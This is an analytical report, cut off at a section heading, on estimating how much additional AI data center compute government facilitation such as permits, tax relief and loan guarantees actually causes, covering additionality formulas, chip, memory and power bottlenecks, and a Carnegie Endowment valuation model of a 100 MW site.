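# Estimating how much additional AI compute government facilitation has caused

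## What counts as additional compute

Additional compute is the AI computing capacity that exists only because a government helped. Companies train and run AI models in data centers, which are buildings full of specialised chips. Private firms build and own most of the large ones, often with government help. Some of the data centers that received help would have been built anyway, perhaps in another state or a few months later, so their capacity doesn't count as additional.

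Stargate is the best-known American case. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced the $500 billion, privately funded data center programme at the White House in January 2025 with the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey by a research group that tracks AI hardware through satellite images and permits, counted seven American sites with over 9 gigawatts (GW) planned and 0.6 GW running in April 2026. Construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, began more than half a year before the announcement, which is evidence against crediting the White House with all of this capacity. But crediting it with none assumes that the companies would have secured land, power and money for the other six sites on the same schedule without government help.

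Facilitation means government help to a private project, short of owning it. Officials convene investors, suppliers and utilities, and give a project political support. They lease or sell public land to a developer. They speed up permits, such as those for construction or an on-site power plant. They grant tax relief, such as an exemption from sales tax on servers. They guarantee loans, so that lenders charge less or agree to lend at all. They also sign offtake agreements, in which a public body commits to buy computing or electricity from a project before it is built. These forms of help address different obstacles, so a tax exemption, for example, does little for a site that is waiting for a transformer.

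### Units and the size of the buildout

Companies usually state the size of a data center in gigawatts, meaning the most power it can draw at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that one gigawatt would serve around a million American homes, and that a gigawatt of data center costs roughly $30 billion to build and equip. The figure may refer to IT power, which runs the computing equipment, or to facility power, which also covers cooling, lighting and other overheads and is typically about 1.3 times as large. Sources use both measures, and mistaking one for the other can cause a large error. The developer of the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of facility power, some 40% more, because the site's closed-loop cooling uses a lot of power in the Texas summer.

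Newer chips do more computing with the same amount of power, so analysts also count compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, come to about 2.3 million H100e. These figures use peak speeds, and real workloads can run slower. Sites can also rank differently by power than by H100e. In Epoch AI's latest data, Amazon's New Carlisle campus has a quarter more IT power than Stargate's Abilene site (1,037 against 824 megawatts) but a fifth less computing capacity (818,000 against 1,019,000 H100e).

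In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centers with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power, which is nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1.246 GW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to almost 1.5 million H100 chips. Texas has 15 of the sites, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. The list is far from complete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the September version, with 86 sites, covered 44% of the world's AI compute.

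World totals come from chip sales instead. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips sold by each chip's maximum power draw, then by 2.5 to allow for everything else a facility needs. Its total as of mid-2026 was tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand of about 31 GW. By Epoch AI's count, the United States held about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China held 15%. If the American share has stayed the same, US capacity was somewhere above 20 GW in mid-2026. This estimate is rough because it applies a 2025 share of cluster performance to a 2026 total based on chip sales.

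Counting chip sales can also overstate working capacity, because delivered chips may not be installed right away. Data centers draw on average only 60 to 80% of the power they could, so counting their power capacity overstates their consumption.

### The quantity to estimate

Additional compute is a difference between two worlds, and it needs a date $t$ and an area $R$ before it has a value:

$$A(t,R) = C_{\text{help}}(t,R) - C_{\text{no help}}(t,R)$$

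Here $C_{\text{help}}$ is the capacity running in the area on that date, and $C_{\text{no help}}$ is the capacity that would have been running there without the help. British appraisal guidance calls the second term the reference case.

The reference case is easy to confuse with the starting level. The *Additionality Guide* (2014) from the Homes and Communities Agency, the former English housing and regeneration body, gives an example in which employment in an area rises from 8,000 to 20,000 over ten years but would have reached 15,000 without the intervention. The gross change is 12,000 jobs and the additional impact is 5,000. The confusion causes a larger error with AI data centers, because the reference case is itself rising very fast. Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A before-and-after comparison would make almost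 any 2025 policy appear to have an enormous effect.

Capacity that received government help can fail to be additional in three ways. Deadweight is activity that would have happened anyway. Relocation is capacity that the help moved without adding to the total. Acceleration is capacity that a developer would have built later without the help. The but-for share is the fraction of helped activity that is not deadweight. Some writers use "but for" for the opposite fraction, so a percentage given under that name without a definition needs checking.

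Whether relocated compute counts as additional depends on the area being measured. If a state attracts a campus from a neighbouring state, the whole campus is additional for that state but none of it is for the country. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, gives the example of a business subsidy that draws in firms from neighbouring places. The Treasury lets officials calculate the benefit to one place but requires them to show the figure for the whole United Kingdom beside it. American announcements, which naturally focus on a single state, would benefit greatly from the same rule.

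Whether acceleration counts as additional depends on the date at which compute is measured. The Homes and Communities Agency treats activity that happens earlier as additional. MHCLG, the British housing ministry, is much stricter in its 2026 technical annex on appraisal. If help to a housing site only speeds up delivery, the annex's flowchart assigns 80 to 100% deadweight, the share that would have happened anyway. The difference mostly reflects time horizons. Six months is a small part of the life of a house, but at the pace of the last two years, it is long enough for the largest AI site to grow by half.

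### The additionality formula

The standard formula appears in English Partnerships' *Additionality Guide* (2008), an earlier edition of the same manual. Writing $A$ for the additional impact, it is:

$$A = GI(1-L)(1-D_p)(1-S)M \;-\; GI^*(1-L^*)(1-D_p^*)(1-S^*)M^*$$

The first half describes the world with the intervention, and the starred half describes the reference case. $GI$ is the gross impact, which for compute is the capacity of the helped project. $L$ is leakage, the share that benefits people outside the target area or group, as would happen if a government wanted capacity for domestic AI developers but a foreign tenant leased the building. $D_p$ is displacement, the share offset by lower output elsewhere in the target area, including from relocation within that area. $S$ is substitution, which occurs when a firm swaps one activity for a similar one to collect the help, for instance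 by closing an old server hall and moving its chips into the subsidised one. $M$ is a multiplier for knock-on activity, such as a second campus that can connect because a utility built a power line for the first.

If the goal is simply capacity located in a given area, leakage is zero. Suppose also that there is no substitution or knock-on activity, and that displacement takes the same share in both worlds. Writing $d$ for $GI^*/GI$, the deadweight share, the formula shrinks to:

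$$A = GI\,(1-d)(1-D_p)$$

This is the version that MHCLG now uses for schemes that add to the supply of housing. The same algebra applies to data centers, though the ministry's suggested percentages do not. Their order is still informative, because the ministry attributes more of the result to the help when the market is less able to remove the obstacle by itself. Deadweight is lowest (0 to 20%) where contaminated land leaves a funding gap that private money will not close, higher (20 to 40%) where the gap is in local infrastructure, and highest (40 to 60%) where the land is split among several owners.

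The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Research to improve the assessment of additionality* (2009) collected figures from over 280 evaluations of British economic development schemes. Mean deadweight was 39.5% at the sub-regional level and 43% at the regional level. Mean displacement rose from 21.5% to 29.6%, as expected, since a larger area contains more of the competitors who lose out. Applying the short formula to these means gives additional activity of about 47% of the gross figure for the sub-region and 40% for the region.

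Those numbers can't safely be applied to data centers. Most of the schemes targeted jobs, skills and small firms, and the researchers warned that the displacement figures transfer poorly to physical outputs. Deadweight in single evaluations ranged from zero to 98%, so the average is a weak guide to any one project. The review does establish that it is unusual for all or none of the supported activity to be additional.

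### A 2 GW campus that opens six months early

Suppose a state helps a developer open a campus there with 2 GW of facility power. Without the help, developers would still have built 2 GW, but all of it would have opened six months later, half in the same state and half in another. For simplicity, the whole campus switches on at once and runs for at least five years. A gigawatt-year is one gigawatt of capacity available for one year.

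| Area | Additional capacity, first six months | Additional capacity afterwards | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that helped | +2 GW | +1 GW | +5.5 GW-years |
| The other state | 0 | −1 GW | −4.5 GW-years |
| Country | +2 GW | 0 | +1 GW-year |
| World | +2 GW | 0 | +1 GW-year |

Counting the whole campus as additional, as a press release might, would give 10 GW-years. The state's true gain is a little over half of that, and the country's is a tenth. National deadweight over five years is therefore 90%, within the range that MHCLG's flowchart gives for pure acceleration. It would be 75% over two years and more than 99% over the 60 years that the Treasury prescribes for new buildings. A deadweight percentage for an accelerated project therefore means very little without a stated time horizon.

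The example also shows how the short formula can be misused. After the first six months, half of the campus is deadweight and half is relocation. Entering 50% for both gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 GW for the country, but the right answer is zero. Displacement has to be a percentage of what remains after deadweight is removed. All of the remaining 1 GW came from the other state, so displacement is 100%. The long formula avoids this mistake because it applies displacement separately to the capacity built with the help and the capacity built without it, which gives 2 × (1 − 0.5) − 1 × (1 − 0) = 0.

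Small changes to this scenario change the result considerably. If the half destined for the other state would have opened there on the early date, the country gains only 1 GW for six months, or 0.5 GW-years. If that half would have gone abroad instead, the country gains an extra 1 GW for as long as the campus runs, and the world figure does not change.

The world row is the least certain, because it holds only if the chips for an early opening would otherwise have sat idle. If chip makers already sell everything they can produce, the early campus takes its chips from other buyers and the world gains no compute, even during the six months. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of AI capacity in Europe, argues that hosting more compute there would probably leave the world total unchanged, since the supply chain is producing chips at close to its maximum. The country hosting the early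 campus would still gain whatever it took from foreign buyers. If three-quarters of the buyers who lost out were American, in line with the American share of clusters, the national gain during the six months would be 0.5 GW instead of 2 GW. These estimates all depend on the binding constraint, the input whose shortage currently limits how much compute anyone can switch on.

Counting in H100e complicates matters further, because campuses that open later get better chips. Abilene's 1.2 GW holds about 1 million H100e, while Epoch AI projects 4.2 million for the 2 GW in Shackelford County, due for completion more than two years later. On those figures, a six-month delay gives a campus over 20% more computing power per gigawatt. A campus that opens six months early therefore has a head start, but it has less computing power than the later campus would have had once open. If nobody replaces its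 chips, its lead in cumulative computing is gone a little over two years after the later campus would have opened. This is a crude interpolation between two sites, but it is a reason to be wary of treating gigawatts brought forward as a pure gain.

### Why nobody can observe the counterfactual

Additional compute is the difference between what a developer builds with government help and what it would build without it. Only one of these can be observed, because a developer either receives the help or does not, and nobody can rerun 2025 without the White House event. *Electricity demand reduction measurement verification and additionality*, a report on energy-saving schemes, describes additionality as elusive because proving it means comparing real events with a hypothetical scenario. National totals don't solve the problem. Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips are typically uncertain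 by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and if the world total had an error of that size, a 2 GW campus would be too small to detect. The British guides reach a similar conclusion about jobs and houses, and tell officials to work upwards from individual projects.

Bottom-up estimates rely on asking the people involved, who have reasons to overstate the effect of government help. A company that wants a loan or a tax exemption does better if officials believe it would otherwise go elsewhere, and only the company knows its real plans. In one of MHCLG's teaching examples, an aerospace manufacturer asks for a government loan and claims that without it the investment will go abroad. The ministry assumes full additionality to keep the arithmetic simple, but adds that this is very unlikely in practice.

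Officials also have a reason to overstate their effect, because they get credit for the projects they helped and a larger effect makes the programme look better. HM Treasury regards over-optimism among the officials who prepare appraisals as systematic, and requires them to reduce expected benefits and lengthen expected timetables. With data centers, officials may be further tempted to count the capacity a company has announced instead of what is running. At Stargate in April 2026, announced capacity was about fifteen times running capacity.

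Evaluators of City Challenge, a British urban regeneration programme of the 1990s, asked both recipients and programme managers how much would have happened anyway, known as deadweight. The Homes and Communities Agency reproduces the answers. For development schemes, the category closest to data centers, recipients put deadweight at 16% and managers at 40%. Across all types of help, the averages were 17% and 31%. This fits the suspicion that recipients exaggerate what the help did for them. For business support, however, the firms put deadweight at 36% and the managers at 15%. So it is not safe to correct every company's account downwards by a fixed amount, or to assume that the officials' figure is more accurate. The evaluators averaged the two answers to get 28% for development schemes, but both groups had reasons to guess low, and the true figure could well be higher than either answer.

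## Which shortage limits the buildout

A data center needs chips, memory, a site with power, money and customers all at once, so the scarcest of these limits how much compute government help can add. If chips are the scarcest, a government that opens more sites adds nothing to total compute, even if the developer could not have built its site without the help.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

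Measure each input by the gigawatts of compute that it could support. If the inputs combine in fixed proportions, running capacity equals the smallest of them:

$$C = \min(\text{chips},\ \text{memory},\ \text{powered sites},\ \text{money},\ \text{customers})$$

New powered sites add compute only when sites are the scarcest input, and they can add at most the gap between sites and the next scarcest input. Suppose the world has chips for 10 GW, powered sites for 12 GW, and plenty of everything else. It runs 10 GW, and would still run 10 GW if governments helped developers open another 2 GW of sites. If it instead had chips for 12 GW and sites for 10 GW, the same help would raise the total from 10 to 12 GW. Another 2 GW of sites after that would add nothing, because all the chips would already be in use.

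The same rule applies within a site, which needs land, permits, a grid connection, transformers, a building and electricians to wire it. Even if a shortage of powered sites limits the buildout, facilitation adds compute only if it supplies the part the site lacks.

Totals can also hide a shortage inside one company. Suppose company A has chips for 6 GW and sites for 4 GW, while company B has chips for 4 GW and sites for 8 GW. Together they have chips for 10 GW and sites for 12 GW, so chips are scarcer overall, but only 8 GW is running because A has no sites for a third of its chips. Another 2 GW of sites for A would raise the running total to 10 GW. But if A can rent B's empty sites, the total reaches 10 GW without any help, and the new sites add nothing.

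### When more sites bring more chips

Extra sites can add a little compute even when new chips are scarce, so it is too strict to assume that chips and sites are used in fixed proportions. An operator that is short of power may retire old chips to make room for newer ones, but with spare sites it can run both. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, mentions that Meta plans to keep some older data centers running longer because it can't get new servers fast enough.

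Orders probably matter more. A company that expects to lack power will buy fewer chips, as CNAS points out, and weaker orders give chip makers less reason to expand. More sites can raise orders and, after a delay, output. The size of the response depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by 1%. In a standard supply-and-demand model, the additional compute is roughly:

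$$\Delta C = \Delta D\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\eta}$$

Here $\Delta D$ is the extra demand for chips at the old price, $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of supply to AI buyers, and $\eta$ is the percentage by which those buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. If $\eta = 1$ and extra demand is 2 GW, the additional compute is zero when supply can't respond at all and only the price rises, 0.4 GW when the elasticity of supply is 0.25, and 1.6 GW when it is 4. Extra demand of 2 GW is a high estimate for 2 GW of new sites, because a few more data halls hardly change anyone's plans if some already stand empty.

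Supply to AI buyers can rise even when factories can't make any more, because AI companies can outbid phone makers. The size of the increase depends on the share of output AI companies already buy. If total output is fixed and both groups of buyers are equally sensitive to price, the formula reduces to $\Delta C = \Delta D\,(1-s)$, where $s$ is AI companies' share.

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the computing, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's advanced logic in 2025, but over 90% of its advanced packaging and HBM. At those shares, 2 GW of extra demand would yield enough extra logic for nearly 1.8 GW, but enough packaging and memory for only 0.2 GW. A chip needs all three, so only 0.2 GW would be added. AI buyers may well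 be less sensitive to price than other buyers. If they cut back only a quarter as much as others when prices rise, the addition grows to about 0.6 GW. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the same policy could have a large effect in one year and almost none in another, depending on which component is short.

Over a longer period, manufacturers can expand production. Epoch AI collected lead times for chips, buildings and power plants in 2025, and the newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* gives International Energy Agency (IEA) figures for electrical equipment and memory.

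| Input | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought from existing production | About 6 months | Epoch AI |
| High-end memory | 1–2 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Data center | 1–2 years | Epoch AI |
| Major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Very large power plant | 2–3 years | Epoch AI |
| Transformers | 2–3 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| New cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | Epoch AI |
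| Gas turbines | 5 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |

A developer that orders its chips on the day it gets its land gives a chip maker roughly enough notice to upgrade a factory, but not to build one.

Chip makers don't always expand when they have advance notice of demand. Past booms ended in gluts, and CNAS counts three main memory producers now, down from more than 20 significant ones in the 1990s. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether the demand is real. Government help might reassure chip makers somewhat if it makes future sites more certain, but nobody seems to have measured this.

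### Chips and memory

Advanced packaging was the first part of the chip supply chain to run short in this period. From late 2024 to early 2025, the four big designers took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its monthly capacity from 35,000 to 40,000 wafers at the end of 2024 to 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, according to estimates that Epoch AI compiled. Packaging supply was therefore inelastic for months rather than years. Packaging still matters, though. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because Google could not get enough of it.

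Memory became the tighter limit during 2025. The same four designers used nearly all the HBM made in the second half of that year. Epoch AI found that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Manufacturers can convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, but each gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The price of some ordinary memory rose more than 600% in 2025.

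The market researcher IDC now puts AI's share of available memory capacity at about half, counting multiyear supply agreements and locked-in orders, as *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reported in December. IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027. This decline is evidence that AI companies can still get more memory by outbidding other buyers, so the supply of AI chips is not completely fixed. But as AI's share grows, less memory is left to bid away from other buyers. IDC does not expect the shortage to ease until late 2028, according to *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026). The head of the memory company Team Group gives a similar date in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026).

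Advanced logic was the easiest of the three to obtain in 2025, but supply tightened soon after. TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, which make the newest AI processors, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at close to or above 100% by the end of the year. In November 2025, Wei said demand was roughly three times what TSMC could make. CNAS reports that TSMC has sold all its capacity for the next generation, 2-nanometre chips, through 2028. Wei said in April 2026 that supply would not catch up with demand until 2027.

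### Power and grid equipment

The evidence for a shortage of powered sites is just as recent. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 used satellite measurements to count 93 large AI data centers under construction, which will need about 50 GW. That is more than twice the facility power of all the sites on Epoch AI's November list. A data center takes two or three years to build, and a high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long. In several large markets, announced projects would draw more power than the whole local system now supplies at its peak.

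The difference in construction times is better evidence of a shortage than announced projects are, because developers often request grid connections at several sites and build at only one. If chips take two years and a substation takes five, a sudden rise in demand leaves chips without power until substations are built, unless developers find another source.

Many American developers are trying to do so with gas plants on site. With this behind-the-meter power, they don't have to wait for a grid connection, but they do have to wait for turbines. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report from earlier in 2026, estimates that on-site gas plants need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the load they serve to keep the power reliable, so a 1 GW data center would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. Only about a fifth of the American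 projects had begun clearing land or building. A government that approves such a plant quickly helps only if the developer already has its turbines or a firm delivery date for them.

The IEA treats power as one of several limits. *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation from June (Kauf, 2026), listed six bottlenecks: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging. Governments have some control over grid connections and transmission lines but very little over the other four, at least within a couple of years.

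### Money and customers

Financing has been less of an obstacle than the sums involved would suggest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how data centers and chips were financed for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion of debt, about $35 billion for chips and $15 billion for five sites.

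Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. The larger part of that guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unguaranteed part pays 8.5%. Some of the difference reflects the order in which lenders are repaid, so the guarantee lowers the interest rate by at most 2.75 percentage points. Lenders were willing to lend to Anthropic even without Broadcom's backing, so a government loan guarantee for a similar project might make the debt cheaper without adding any compute.

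The Information's account of a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda takes the opposite view, that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. These firms rent out AI chips and have to raise large sums to buy them, so money may well be their tightest limit even if it isn't Google's. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that even at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, capital spending would start to exceed operating cash flow in the third quarter. If lenders lost confidence, money could fairly quickly become the tightest limit for everyone.

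Customers are plentiful overall, but a particular site can lack them. Fermi America planned a 17 GW campus at Amarillo, Texas, and raised $746 million on the stock market. In April 2026, Energy Central reported that the company had no tenant, no buildings and no chief executive. Faster permits for that site would not have increased the world's supply of compute, but a government promise to buy computing might have increased it.

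### Idle chips and late sites

The most direct sign of a site shortage would be chips in storage. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could have chips in inventory that it was unable to plug in because it lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for servers (remarks collected by the investor Tunguz). This is good evidence that Microsoft was short of sites at that time, but it does not show that the whole industry was. Microsoft could also partly solve the problem by renting halls from others.

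Within months, executives were complaining about chips instead of power. Wei said in January 2026 that the bottleneck was TSMC's wafers, not power. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in February that the bottleneck goes back and forth and was, "right now, again", chips. In March, OpenAI's chief operating officer said it was memory and had been power in the past. CNAS concludes that power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025 and that chip production took over in 2026. The executives are not neutral, because some sell chips and others want suppliers to build more factories, but they agree on the direction of the change.

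Buyers further down the market were more evenly split. Futurum Group's *Chip Supply Is the Greatest Barrier to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), an April survey, found that 26% of decision-makers named chip supply as their biggest constraint and 23% named power and cooling, a gap too small to show which shortage is the bigger constraint.

In the same month, SynMax, a company that analyses satellite images, found signs of possible delay at 40% of AI data center construction sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. At the Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, workers had cleared six plots but visibly started only one building. OpenAI and Oracle denied that they were behind, but construction executives described a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters. A late building does not prove that its chips are idle, because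 they may have gone to another site.

Reports of the opposite case, a finished and powered hall that is empty for lack of chips, are hard to find. This is weak evidence against a severe chip shortage. Companies plan chip deliveries and construction together, so a company that expects few chips can build more slowly, and few would publicize an empty hall. If they plan well, they run out of chips and sites at about the same time, and more of one would then add little compute without more of the other.

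### Adding compute or moving it

The evidence that sites are the limit is weak, and consists mainly of slow grids and what developers will pay to avoid waiting. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, calculates that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million. If correct, that figure shows that time is valuable to the developer, but not that powering sites sooner would add compute, because companies racing one another for a fixed number of chips would also pay a lot to be ready first. A Stanford course page describes energy as the binding input because its supply grows by 15% a year, against 45% for chip production. That argument is weaker still, because a slow-growing input can have plenty of spare capacity.

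There is better evidence that chips are the limit in 2026. NVIDIA and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and were turned down, which suggests that their customers expected to have room for more chips. But orders can overstate demand, as they did in the last chip shortage, when buyers placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting enough. CNAS also cites the rental price of an H100, which is higher than it was several years ago even though the chip is older. That price includes the use of a building and electricity, so it shows that compute is scarce but not which input is in short supply.

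If chips are the limit, facilitation mainly affects where they go. Suppose the world has chips for 10 GW, and companies fill 7 GW of American sites before putting the other 3 GW abroad. Another 2 GW of American sites would raise the American total to 9 GW and lower the foreign total to 1 GW. This holds only if foreign sites can use the chips that American sites can't. CNAS notes that executives who call chips the bottleneck are already counting on data centers abroad, and that restricting exports to allies could make powered sites the limit again. Facilitation can also change which companies get the chips. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow their compute faster than the world total because most AI compute still belongs to others. Government help for a site could therefore speed up one leading developer even if the world total stays the same.

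How much compute government help adds depends on which input is scarce when the site opens. A data center that gets its permit in December 2026 and takes two years to build will open just as IDC expects the memory shortage to ease. If grid connections are still slow by then, sites could be the limit again, and help given now would add more compute than the 2026 chip shortage suggests. But Tunguz expects new transformer, memory and turbine plants to start delivering in 2027 and 2028, and warns of overcapacity if software revenue disappoints. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the same risk for memory. In a glut, demand would be the limit, and neither more sites nor more chips would add anything.

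The best way to tell the two positions apart is to see what happens to the chips when a site runs late. If sites are the limit, the chips go into storage, and the gap between chips sold and chips running widens. If chips are the limit, another operator with a hall ready installs them within weeks, and the world total of running chips barely changes. A similar reallocation happened on the supply side in March 2026. Regulatory uncertainty had stalled sales of NVIDIA's H200 chip to China, so NVIDIA moved the manufacturing capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, for which OpenAI, Google and others had confirmed orders. Buyers were waiting for that capacity, which suggests that chips were the limit that spring. The evidence is not conclusive, because the new chips would reach data centers only months later, and some could still have ended up waiting for power. Checking would require delivery and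 installation dates for individual sites, which companies rarely publish.

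## Financial models of what changes a developer's decision

Even when sites are the tightest limit on compute, a helped project may be deadweight. Financial models test for this by putting a price on the help. An analyst adds up a project's revenue and costs over its lifetime, once with the help and once without, and checks whether the difference is large enough to matter. Later money is worth less than earlier money, so the analyst discounts each year's cash flow:

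$$V = \sum_t \frac{\text{revenue}_t - \text{cost}_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

$V$ is the project's value today, and $r$ is the discount rate, the yearly return investors require. Costs include the chips and the building. The project is worth building if $V$ is above zero. Government help worth $h$ changes whether the project goes ahead only if $V$ is below zero by less than $h$. The help changes where the project is built if a rival site was better by less than $h$. It changes when the project opens if it removes a delay or makes an earlier start worth the extra cost.

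### The Carnegie Endowment's model

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) built a model of this kind for the Carnegie Endowment in *The Compute Coalition*. The model values the same hypothetical 100-megawatt (MW) data center in each of ten countries. Frontier sites are now ten times as large, but most costs grow in proportion to capacity, so the model's percentages should carry over to them fairly well.

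The calculation starts with time to power, which is about two years in the United States. That figure averages the case where the developer runs gas turbines on site until the grid connection is ready and the case where it waits for the grid. The site then takes another year to reach full capacity. It uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, which the owner replaces every four years.

Revenue comes from renting out the chips at $10 an hour each, with customers using them 70% of the time. At full capacity the site initially earns nearly $200 million a month, which implies about 39,000 chips. The rental price falls each year as better chips appear. The developer is a large technology company that pays from its own cash, and the discount rate is about 6% after inflation. At the end of twelve years the model adds a terminal value (what the business would still be worth) of eight times its average annual earnings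 before interest, tax and depreciation.

The estimate for the American site is roughly $10 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues then changed one input at a time. For each loss, the last column below gives the delay that would cost about the same, interpolated from their results for different delays.

| Change to the US site | Loss of value | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million | 12 months |
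| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | 9 months |
| Six-month delay | $353 million | 6 months |
| State tax incentives removed | $338 million | 6 months |
| Moderate server tariffs | $172 million | 3 months |
| Turbine cost doubles (on-site power only) | $168 million | 3 months |
| Federal bonus depreciation removed | $61 million | 1 month |

The moderate tariff is 20% on servers assembled in Taiwan, and buyers pay 60% of it. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable income at once instead of over several years.

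Most of the loss from delay comes from discounting. At a 6% discount rate, an asset worth $10 billion today is worth $9.43 billion if the whole project happens a year later. That is a loss of $566 million, within about 4% of the model's figure. The two figures are further apart for shorter delays because the model discounts by whole years, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn makes the delay results "spiky".

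A delay therefore costs much less than the revenue of the missing months. Three months of revenue at full capacity is close to $600 million, but a three-month delay lowers the value by only $178 million, because the developer also pays for its chips later and still gets a full working life out of them. Sales pitches tend to use the revenue figure. On Nvidia's November earnings call, its finance chief, Colette Kress, estimated that a 1 GW site earns nearly $50 billion a year and could gain over $10 billion by opening a quarter early (王 and 谭, 2026, *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租*). Her estimate assumes about twice as much revenue per megawatt as Carnegie's and does not subtract any costs.

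Discounting may still understate how much an AI developer loses from delay. A company that gets its compute first can train a better model, win customers and use the model in its own research. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list these advantages among the reasons delay matters, but the published method has no term for them.

### Why chips and prices outweigh land

Computing equipment makes up most of an AI data center's capital cost, and companies pay about the same for it everywhere. Bank of America puts its share at about 80%, an estimate the Carnegie paper reproduces. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 64% for processor boards, server racks and networking. If a government made everything except computing equipment 10% cheaper, total capital cost would fall by only 2% to 4%.

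Land is a small part of even that remainder. A 100 MW site needs at most 250 acres, which would cost $61 million at an average price of $244,000 an acre. If a government gave the land away, it would help the project about as much as getting it running a month sooner. Land with a power connection sells for far more because buyers are paying for the connection.

Revenue affects the site's value more than any cost that governments control. In the model, a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5%, or $850 million, to the hypothetical site's value, because higher prices don't make the site more expensive to run. If 5% of revenue equals 8.5% of value, lifetime revenue must be 1.7 times value, which implies about $17 billion of discounted revenue and $7 billion of discounted costs, after tax and including the terminal value.

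The site's value therefore depends heavily on the assumed rental price. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put two similar Nvidia chips at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour in the last week of November 2026, which supports Carnegie's $10. But in a single week, one price rose and the other fell by about 5%. If such a change lasted, it would affect the site's value more than a year's delay would.

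Long contracts have much lower hourly prices. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives July prices for Nvidia's newer GB300 of $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4 on a six-year one. If Carnegie's price path started at $6.75 and fell at the same rate, the site would be worth about $4.5 billion instead of $10 billion. If it started at $4.12, the site would be worth nothing. Six-year contracts could still be profitable, because their price stays at about $4 instead of falling from there.

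The finding that time matters more than electricity also depends on the rental price of compute. A delay costs a roughly fixed percentage of the site's value, while doubling the electricity price costs $441 million however profitable the site is. By the arithmetic above, a one-year delay and a doubled electricity price cost the same at a starting rental price of about $8.90. Below that price, the doubling costs more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that power costs matter more when profits are thin. Recently, however, rents have risen. Kress told investors that customers were renewing leases on the older Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, whereas Carnegie assumes that prices fall as chips age.

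A separate cost model from Epoch AI also suggests that a typical site is very profitable at current prices. In that model, the full cost of a 1 GW American site, including the return on capital, is $8.5 billion a year. Ten of Carnegie's sites would initially earn about $24 billion a year. The gap between earnings and cost narrows as the chips age, and the cost rises to $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts only three years.

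### From value to a decision

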